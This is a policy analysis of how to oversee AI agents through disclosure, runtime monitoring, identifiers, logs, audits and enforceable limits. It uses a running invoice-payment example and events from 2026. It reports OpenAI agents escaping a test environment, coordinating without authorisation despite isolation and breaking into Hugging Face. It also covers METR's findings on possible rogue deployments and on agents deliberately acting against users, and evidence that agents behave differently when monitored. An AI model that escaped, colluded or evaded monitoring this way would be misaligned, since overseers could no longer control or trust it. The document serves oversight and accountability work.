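The evidence for both sides came largely from OpenAI's own documents. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concedes that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring the safeguards regardless of autonomy. It also says that the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. These two observations make the company's confidence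 harder to justify, though neither proves that the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and requires only that it be honest about following the plan. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

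Disclosure helped outsiders notice a possible breach quickly. It did less to settle whether a breach had occurred, because OpenAI had written the rule, chosen the tests and explained afterwards what the rule meant. A regulator could have rejected that explanation, but only after deciding how to interpret the company's own document.

The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The models involved were the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026). Johnston said the attack clearly demonstrated long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Other experts argued that the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified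 adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly answer Fortune's questions about this. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at that level, but acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute about how severe the exploited flaws had to be.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) focuses on the July attack rather than the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. This somewhat supports the idea that public promises can create legal risk, although the complaint's caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, which California had long before SB 53. Because the lawsuit came after the attack, it could at most help establish responsibility and prevent a repeat.

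### Extending disclosure to agents at work

Critics object that system cards and safety frameworks mostly describe a model before its release and contain little about what agents do afterwards. Supporters answer that disclosure should also cover internal deployment, because a developer's most capable agents may work inside the company before the public knows they exist. Bommasani and colleagues compare internal deployment with biosecurity, where rules govern dangerous research inside a laboratory whether or not the laboratory releases a product. The confidential summaries that California and Illinois require are a first step toward covering internal deployment.

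The GPT-5.3-Codex system card suggests what more detailed disclosure could contain. OpenAI reports that it monitors all internal use of Codex that runs through its standard software, but only after the fact, so the monitoring cannot adequately prevent harm. This admission is more useful than another test score for judging the company's control over its agents. But publishing it did not by itself secure better control. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI missed signs of agents escaping in the weeks before the July attack and that, by its own account, the company learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The test environment may have been monitored differently from the Codex system described in February, but in both cases OpenAI could find out too late to intervene.

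In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more specific duty. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the framework would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in building new models. This matters because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones. According to OpenAI's blueprint, early signs of it are already visible, and *Trust but Verify* lists it among the problems California still has to address.

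According to the group's earlier blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), disclosure would be useful because, if only the leading developers know what their newest systems can do, nobody else can tell whether safety standards have fallen behind. However, the group does not think disclosure is enough. The most important part of its plan is binding federal standards, supported by independent checks and transparency.

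These proposals would reveal more about agents that work for AI developers, but they would not help the company with the invoice agent. As a partial remedy for ordinary business use, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models could publish periodic reports on how widely customers use them. Such reports might show that thousands of firms use a model to handle payments, but not that one agent had changed a supplier's bank details.

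### What the argument depends on

Disclosure can only help if the developer knows what is happening. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the value of transparency "is naturally limited by the information these developers have", which is one reason they also want outside evaluation. If OpenAI did learn of the July attack from its victim, no disclosure rule could have made it report the attack before then.

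The case for disclosure also assumes that legal duties produce specific information and better conduct. But a developer that can be penalized for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vaguer one, which would be harder to enforce and less informative to lawmakers. One dispute about one framework cannot show whether companies respond this way.

The case for disclosure first also assumes that people oversee agents better when they receive more information. The Midas Project found the discrepancy at OpenAI quickly, but it is a specialist group that looks for broken promises. A finance clerk with hundreds of invoices to approve has less time and different expertise, so disclosure that works for expert readers may not work for everyday supervision.

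Disclosures about agents must also rest on reliable evidence. OpenAI states that its monitoring suggests GPT-5.3-Codex has a low propensity for misalignment, or acting against its developer's intentions. That monitoring began as an extension of work to detect deception in models' reasoning traces. If a trace does not reflect why an agent acted, a company could publish an inaccurate account in good faith.

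Finally, governments can adapt their rules to new failures only if they hear about them. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Supporters of disclosure can reasonably cite this allegation to argue for stronger reporting duties, if those duties cover the failures agents actually have and an authority can obtain the details when a company refuses.

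## The case for watching agents directly

Supporters of direct observation want deployers, regulators and the businesses an agent deals with to see what the agent is doing, rather than rely on documents about its model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue for this on legal grounds in their analysis of the EU's AI Act, and Chan and colleagues describe tools that would put it into practice.

### Why reports written before release go stale

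The AI Act rests on assumptions that Gardhouse and colleagues consider unsafe for agents. It assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that an identifiable company is responsible for each risk. These assumptions suit a credit-scoring model, which an examiner can test against known cases under fixed conditions. But an agent's risks depend on the tools it can access, its permissions and where it works, all of which can change after the provider has filed its paperwork.

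Anthropic repeated its vending-machine experiment with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accurate report on the office trial would not have prepared the newspaper for this. The episode shows that good results can fail to carry over to a new setting, but it involved one system and small sums, so it does not show how often this happens.

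Something similar could happen to the invoice agent if the provider tests it when it can only match invoices to purchase orders, and a customer lets it edit the supplier register six months later. The model would be unchanged, and everything in the original documentation might still be true.

Another difficulty is that Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, which can only be measured when there is a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single decision would be unambiguously correct. The invoice agent is easier to assess because a payment either went to the right supplier or did not.

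Providers must also update their risk assessments and technical documentation, but they can generally do this through periodic reports. A regulator may therefore hold a report that was accurate when the provider wrote it but omits what matters most now.

### Overseers who lack the information

Under the AI Act, information passes from the model developer to the provider and then to the deployer, and each company is supposed to use what it receives to manage risks. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this arrangement fails when the information arrives late or is too general. For example, the provider of a high-risk agent must help the deployer interpret its output and detect its failures. To do that well, the provider needs detailed knowledge of how the underlying model behaves, but the developer's disclosure duties are not specific enough to ensure the provider gets it.

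The makers of the tools an agent uses also shape its behaviour, but they are often outside the chain because they are neither model developers nor providers under the Act. Suppose the invoice agent relies on an outside service to check that a bank account belongs to the named supplier. If that service starts to accept looser name matches, the agent will pay more fraudsters, although its own software has not changed. Even for high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts between providers and their suppliers to ensure that suppliers share information about such changes.

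The gaps widen when agents from different companies interact, because no single company sees the whole exchange. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU start by pooling in the AI Office or another central body the information it already collects under the Act.

### The reply that the Act already requires logs and monitoring

Defenders of the Act can answer that it requires much more than documentation. Providers must build high-risk systems to keep logs automatically and to let people stop them, and deployers must monitor them. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would also make it harder for providers of general-purpose agents to avoid the high-risk category. These providers would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the same materials showed such uses were feasible and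 foreseeable.

Gardhouse and colleagues respond that the duties are weakest where the agent is in use. Article 14 lets the provider either build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to do so. The deployer's own monitoring duty under Article 26 depends on the provider's instructions, so the deployer has little to do if those instructions contain little about monitoring.

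They also call it naive to assume that people can watch an agent in real time and stop it safely. An automatic kill switch works only if its designers anticipated the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and the invoice company cannot recover stolen money by restoring last week's supplier register. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models mentions ways of identifying agents and tools for monitoring incidents as possible safeguards, but lets developers judge which are suitable.

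Part of this criticism is a prediction, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A court might read the duty to follow instructions more strictly than Gardhouse and colleagues do. Technical standards could also fill some of the gaps. The European standards bodies were due to finish standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026, but existing standards do not deal adequately with agents.

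The defence has a more basic weakness for ordinary business agents. Gardhouse and colleagues mostly analyse the agents that the Act covers most fully, those that are high-risk and also run on a systemic-risk model. The invoice agent is not high-risk, so the logging and monitoring duties do not apply to it.

### Agent identifiers

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, where, why and how. They examine agent identifiers, activity logs and runtime monitoring as ways to obtain it, but want more research into the drawbacks before recommending any of them. They also accept that visibility alone gives people harmed by an agent no power to intervene.

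An agent identifier can indicate merely that some AI agent sent a message, or it can point to one particular agent. In an image it might be a watermark. In a request to another program it might be a line of text in the header, the part of a message that software reads first. The identifier can also lead to an "agent card" with further information, such as:

- how the underlying system performed in tests, and any previous incidents;
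- the agent's goal, tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it;
- the user, the provider and the model developer.

Suppose the invoice company's bank accepts payment instructions from agents. The agent's request would carry a credential with a cryptographic signature from a body the bank trusts. The bank's software would check the signature to confirm that the credential was genuine and unaltered, then read the card to see whether the agent may make payments, and up to what amount. The bank could then pay, ask a named member of staff to confirm, or refuse. If a victim later reported a scam, a regulator could use the identifier to find whoever runs the agent and ask them to investigate or shut it down. The credential would not show that the invoice was fraudulent, so the bank would still need some other check.

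An agent that does not identify itself faces no automatic consequence, so the scheme depends on banks, shops and other services requiring identification for access. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent could avoid this by using the ordinary website as a person would, instead of the interface built for software. The service would then have to detect the agent, perhaps with tests like the CAPTCHA puzzles that screen out bots, or demand proof of human identity for risky actions. Agents may learn to pass such tests or forge the proof of identity. Many users may still choose the software interface because it is more convenient.

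### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to turn an agent away

A provider may have good commercial reasons not to identify its agent. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in a public dispute since November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Perplexity's agent buys goods on Amazon for its users, and Amazon objected that it did so without identifying itself as an agent. A lower court issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the agent from making purchases there.

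On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It left that ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

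By 21 September, Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and returned to court against Perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon alleges that what Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit was inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. If the allegation matters to the outcome, technical records may help establish who was visiting the store.

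The August ruling weakened one sanction against agents that remain anonymous, but it concerned the meaning of access and did not give agents a general right to anonymity. Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. This may be too broad, since the court was considering a preliminary injunction and the litigation continues. Retailers can still block agents by technical means, but only if they can recognise them, and agents that identify themselves are the easiest to exclude. Voluntary identification is therefore unlikely to spread far if honest agents lose access while disguised ones keep it.

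### Senator Warner's registry

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released in June 2026, would offer agents access in return for identification. It would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require them to act like fiduciaries, putting the user's interests first (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026)).

A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026), describes how the system would work. The Federal Trade Commission would set security and identity standards and accredit independent bodies to vet the companies that supply agents. Each agent would have to be linked to its human operator's identity, and users could grant or withdraw permission for it to act. Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers would have to let users choose at least one supplier that meets the standards, so a large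 shop could no longer turn away every outside agent.

On this account, the registry would list approved suppliers rather than every deployed agent. A bank could check whether a supplier had passed the vetting, but it would need an identifier to know which agent had sent a payment and a log to know why. The draft also focuses on consumers and large platforms, so it might do little about an agent that pays one company's bills.

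A separate House bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would require web crawlers (programs that collect material from websites) to identify themselves and disclose their purpose. The Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties from violators, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026). The bill targets companies that gather data for AI, and it is unclear whether it would cover agents that shop or make payments.

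### Activity logs

Chan and colleagues suggest that a log could record what the agent stores in memory and any changes to the model, as well as inputs, actions and reasoning. They think the level of detail should depend partly on the risk. A brief log for the invoice agent might list only payments and changes to bank details. An investigator would see that the account number changed on Tuesday, but would need a fuller log to discover that the new number came from the fraudster's email.

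Both the company that runs an agent and the companies whose tools it uses can keep logs. The operator's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool company's logs are better for understanding the effects of the tool itself. For example, a bank might notice that agents at twelve customers had all started to pay the same new account, which none of those customers could see from its own logs.

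How long to keep a log depends on how slowly the harm appears. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that recruits staff over a long period and whose biases might become apparent only when somebody compares many employers. Such logs may need to be kept after the agent is retired, and investigators may have to combine them with the logs of its replacement.

Companies often keep records for shorter periods. Some cloud companies promise business customers that they will not log a model's inputs and outputs, and one such arrangement at Google kept records for 72 hours. In the invoice case, the supplier complains after five weeks, so a 72-hour record would already have been deleted, but one kept for the six months that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems would still be available.

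Lawmakers have begun to ask for common standards. In September 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, a year after enactment to publish standards for verifying agents' actions, evaluating their security and keeping tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also maintain a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents, which would help because a company cannot monitor an agent it does not know it has.

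The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The cybersecurity firm Palo Alto Networks and several other companies and trade groups support the bill. Tamper-proofing would stop someone from rewriting a log after a fraud, but it cannot guarantee that the entries were accurate when written.

### Runtime monitoring

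Because agents work so fast, Chan and colleagues expect software to do most runtime monitoring. It could look for:

- activities or tools outside the agent's permissions;
- leaks of sensitive information;
- use above a set limit;
- patterns that are unusual for that agent.

A monitor can also flag an action because a mistake would do serious harm, even if nothing about the action looks wrong. Examples include making a very large transaction or creating many sub-agents, which are agents that the first one starts to handle parts of its task. The operator could then pause the action until the user explicitly approves it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Chan and colleagues also suggest letting users ask for a person to review any decision to block their agent.

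For the invoice agent, the monitor would sit between the agent and the bank. It would check each payment against the supplier's previous account number, the usual amounts and the agent's spending limit. A payment that passed would go ahead immediately. If the account number had changed, the monitor would hold the payment until staff had called the supplier on a phone number already on file.

Some problems can't be detected by watching one agent alone. If several companies' pricing agents collude, each price may look ordinary. A monitor would have to check whether the agents' prices move together too closely, and it would need identifiers to tell the agents apart.

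Monitoring is poorly suited to harms that build up over months, because nobody can recognise them at the time. Stopping an agent may also leave its sub-agents running. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that no methods existed to determine when an agent had created a sub-agent.

### What checking 2,000 payments would involve

Suppose ten of the invoice agent's 2,000 payments on one day are bad, and a clerk reads 50 payments chosen at random. The sample has a 97.5% chance (1,950 in 2,000) of missing any given bad payment. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.975 to the tenth power, or 78%, so the clerk has only about a 22% chance of seeing even one. To raise that chance to 90%, the clerk would have to read about 410 payments a day.

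Now suppose the company uses a monitor that catches 90% of bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It would catch nine of the ten bad payments and flag about 20 of the 1,990 good ones, so staff would receive about 29 alarms, nine of them for bad payments.

| | Reading 50 payments at random | Using the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Payments a person examines** | 50 | About 29 |
| **Bad payments among them, on average** | 0.25 | 9 |
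| **Bad payments that nobody examines, on average** | 9.75 | 1 |
| **Good payments held up** | None, if the clerk reads them after payment | About 20 |

The strongest practical argument for direct observation is that the monitor directs staff to far more bad payments for less reading. But more than two-thirds of its alarms are false, and that proportion rises when fraud is rarer. On a day with one bad payment, staff would receive about 21 alarms, of which fewer than one on average would be correct. The benefit also depends on staff continuing to check each alarm properly and on the clerk recognising a bad payment.

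The 90% and 1% are assumptions, and a real monitor may be less predictable. If all ten bad payments use the same trick, the monitor could catch every one or miss every one. Even with a good monitor, it makes sense to keep reading a small random sample. Random reading is inefficient, but it can reveal a kind of fraud that nobody has written a rule for. It also lets the company estimate how much the monitor misses without waiting for suppliers to complain.

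### Objections to direct observation

#### Privacy

If people use agents to shop, write letters and manage their money, a record of an agent's activity is close to a record of its user's life. It may also be easier to collect, because the activity passes through a single company. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies could abuse such records for surveillance, and propose collecting less information where the risk is lower and restricting who can see it. Statistics or records without names might be enough for most purposes. An investigator who wanted identifiable records would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. There is a precedent in financial regulation, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders only when their transactions exceed a threshold.

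Researchers can also avoid using private logs by giving agents test tasks, an approach noted in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). This protects users but has some of the same limits as reports written before release. A test shows only how the agent handles the researcher's task in the researcher's setting, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite evidence that agents may behave differently when they expect monitoring.

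The invoice agent raises fewer privacy concerns than a personal assistant would. Its logs would still contain suppliers' bank details and prices, so the company would have reason to limit access to the logs.

#### Concentration of power

If banks and shops accept only agents from certified companies, people will have to use those companies, even if they log too much or serve some users badly. A fault in one popular agent would also affect more people. Dominant platforms might use certification as a pretext for excluding competitors. The Ninth Circuit raised a related concern when it lifted the ban on Perplexity's agent, saying the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

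Cheap and open certification could reduce this danger. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites, as a possible model. A similar body could let people who build their own agents get identifiers without going through a large company. Lawmakers could also require identifiers only for high-risk services, or only from businesses above a certain size. These measures would help small developers, but services would still have to decide which certifiers to trust.

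#### Cost

Companies use agents to save labour, and Gardhouse and colleagues concede that effective oversight can undermine that purpose. Regulators also have too few people who could analyse logs, so if every company sent its logs to a regulator, most would probably go unread. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, while METR, a private organisation that works almost entirely on risks from advanced agents, had 30. METR offered research engineers between $200,000 and $340,000 a year, compared with $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical posts at the AI Office.

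It is cheaper for companies to monitor their own agents and for regulators to request records when they have a reason. The invoice calculation suggests that this could be manageable, because staff would examine about 29 payments instead of 2,000. This arrangement would be harder to justify for work without clear rules to check, such as hiring. Visibility may also bring commercial benefits. *Governing AI Agents* argues that consumers are unlikely to trust agents with important tasks without it.

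#### Agents outside any platform

Anyone can download a model with public weights, build an agent around it and run it on their own computer. No outside company would then see the agent's inputs and outputs or attach an identifier to it. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for unusually large deployments and ask the customers running them to show that they monitor their agents. Banks and other services could also refuse agents without trusted credentials. The earlier objections apply to both proposals, because a few cloud companies would be watching much of the economy and a small number of certifiers might control access to it.

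Liability offers a less intrusive incentive. Courts and regulators could treat a company more leniently after an accident if it had kept logs and used identifiers, as US health-privacy regulators can when a firm has followed recognised standards. This might persuade the invoice company, which has assets to lose and which suppliers can find and sue. It would not deter a fraudster who runs an agent on a home computer and makes it imitate a human customer. The bank or shop dealing with that agent would have the best chance of catching it, because the business would have its own records of what the supposed customer did.

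## The case for outside verification and enforceable limits

A bank that finds a suspicious agent in its own records can block it but cannot find out what the agent is doing elsewhere or make the provider fix it. Supporters of outside verification want independent auditors who can examine the agent's activity elsewhere and authorities who can require the provider to fix the problem.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for third parties to verify the safety and security claims of companies whose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art, and to judge those companies' practices against relevant standards. Publication can't replace these audits, they argue, because many important details are legitimately secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. Other industries' experience with companies "checking their own homework" also gives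 the public reason to doubt companies' assessments of themselves.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's unpublished evidence about how long the model could work independently.

Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But the practice they recommend is common elsewhere, as companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms.

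### What an auditor can learn with more access

Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. An examiner with only public documents can check whether a company's statements are consistent. For the invoice agent, the examiner might notice that the model's system card contains no tests involving payments. But Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

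An examiner who can *query the model or agent* sees how it responds to chosen inputs but can't see inside it, so this is often called black-box access. Suppose an examiner sends the invoice agent 300 forged invoices and it refuses them all. If the agent normally accepted 1% of such forgeries, it would refuse 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). So the examiner can be fairly confident that the agent accepts fewer than 1% of them. But this applies only to the kinds of forgery the examiner tried, and only to agents with the same tools and permissions as the test version.

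*Internal records and staff* can show what happened in real use. The activity log might show that the invoice agent changed 40 account numbers last month and that clerks phoned to confirm only 12. An engineer might mention that another customer reported the same fraud in the spring, which no test would have uncovered. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records, training processes and the internal workings of models, in proportion to the audit's scope.

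They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
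- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Even a good audit today therefore leaves some possibility that the company has misled the auditor.

Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that the invoice agent can't edit bank details should expire when someone gives the agent that ability. They recommend combining periodic in-depth reviews with automatic monitoring of the parts that change quickly.

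Their proposal focuses on model developers. An audit of the firm that trained the invoice agent's model would reveal little about the permissions the company gave the agent. Someone would also have to examine the provider's product and how the company set it up.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The closest thing so far to a cross-company audit of AI agents took place by invitation, and the nonprofit METR published the results in May 2026 as its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used these models in-house.

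METR's access depended on agreements it negotiated with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). According to a summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

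METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some came from system cards and other public reports, and companies told METR about others privately. A failure rate can't be calculated from this number because nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded or how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

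The exercise suggests that outsiders with access can learn things they would not learn from published documents. It also covered whole companies rather than one model at release, an approach METR considers more promising for assessing risks from misaligned agents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which METR carried out between August and October 2026.

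But METR had no power to make any company tighten its controls. Two months after it published the report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents coordinated for days in ways OpenAI had not authorised, although the attack did not quite match the danger METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. A regulator with the same evidence in May could have demanded changes, although it might not have picked the right ones.

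### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how its agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data and run more experiments.

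The agreement covered seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already recommended for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The period they examined also excluded earlier unauthorised communication between agents, which began during training in May, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

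The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation would need, most of which it did not fully have at OpenAI:

| Access METR recommends | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board |
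| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data for similar behaviour | How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also stated publicly that, beyond what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust a redacted report without seeing what was removed.

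METR stands by its findings and praises OpenAI for being forthcoming. It also admits that it needs good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Even a conscientious investigator may write more cautiously if the next investigation depends on the company's goodwill.

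Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators "did a good job" but barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. A letter published by Capitol Releases (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. The investigation's detailed account of what the agents did helps people judge the agents' behaviour. But it could not establish whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner or responded better, which matters most for holding the company responsible.

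### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The dispute matters for auditing because Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, according to the researchers' letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no more specific reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

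The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three allege OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak said the company's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

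The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have had a sound confidentiality rule that the researchers broke, or it may have applied an unclear rule to people whose views it disliked. In either case, other employees now have reason to hesitate before answering an outside investigator's questions. A law could reduce this problem by defining what auditors may ask for and protecting staff who provide it. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides what is too sensitive to share, and employees take the risk of misjudging it.

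### Limits that work whatever the agent decides

Somebody still has to act on the information an audit produces. Supporters of enforceable limits also want to restrict what an agent can do, whether or not anybody fully understands or trusts it. Most of these restrictions are controls that companies already apply to employees.

**Narrow permissions.** Removing the invoice agent's power to change suppliers' bank details would stop the fraud, but staff would have to handle genuine changes themselves. If ten suppliers a day changed banks and each check took 15 minutes, staff would spend two and a half hours a day on checks.

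**Spending caps.** Suppose the company does let the agent change bank details, but its bank limits payments to recently changed accounts to a total of €5,000 a day. If nobody notices the fraud for five weeks, or 25 working days, the company can lose at most €125,000 through those accounts. This is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices, so halving either one halves the maximum loss. The cap does not prevent fraud, and a patient fraudster could stay below it, but it does prevent a fraudster from emptying the company's account in a single day.

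**Separate approval for irreversible acts.** Staff can easily correct a wrong note in a supplier's file, but the company may never recover money sent to a fraudster. It could therefore require a clerk to approve the first payment to any new account. The clerk would need a login that the agent cannot use. Otherwise, the agent could approve its own payments. This control offers little protection if clerks approve everything out of habit.

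Both the company and its bank should be able to cancel the agent's access to the account without the agent's cooperation. The company also needs another way to pay suppliers in the meantime, or managers will be reluctant to cancel its access. Cancelling access prevents further bad payments but does not recover money already sent.

These controls suit some kinds of work better than others. A company can stop a recruitment agent from rejecting anyone without a manager's approval, but no spending cap or access restriction will make the agent rank applicants fairly.

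Permissions can also allow more than the people who grant them realise. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents involved in the July attack from one another, but METR found that they could exchange messages using only the minimal permission they needed to install software. A company's statement that it has restricted an agent therefore needs checking too.

Auditors can check many limits more easily than they can predict an agent's behaviour. For example, an auditor can test a spending cap by trying to send a payment above it from a test account. The bank should refuse the payment, whatever model the agent runs on. The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever someone changes the settings, but software could automate much of this.

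### Who could impose the limits

A careful company will adopt many of these controls for its own protection. The dispute is whether an authority should be able to require them, especially when the harm would fall on people outside the company.

California considered this approach before it settled on disclosure. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits of leading AI companies' safety practices and a kill switch to shut a model down. SB 53 left out both. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. Calvin argued that the earlier bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to prevent such losses of control.

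Both men had supported the bill. Nobody can know whether its auditors would have looked at the right test environment in time, but they would not have needed OpenAI's invitation. Interest in shutdown powers has since revived in Congress, where Rep. Lieu's office published an August article titled *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so all three differ from OpenAI's proposal for a single federal framework.

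| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| **Distinctive approach** | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
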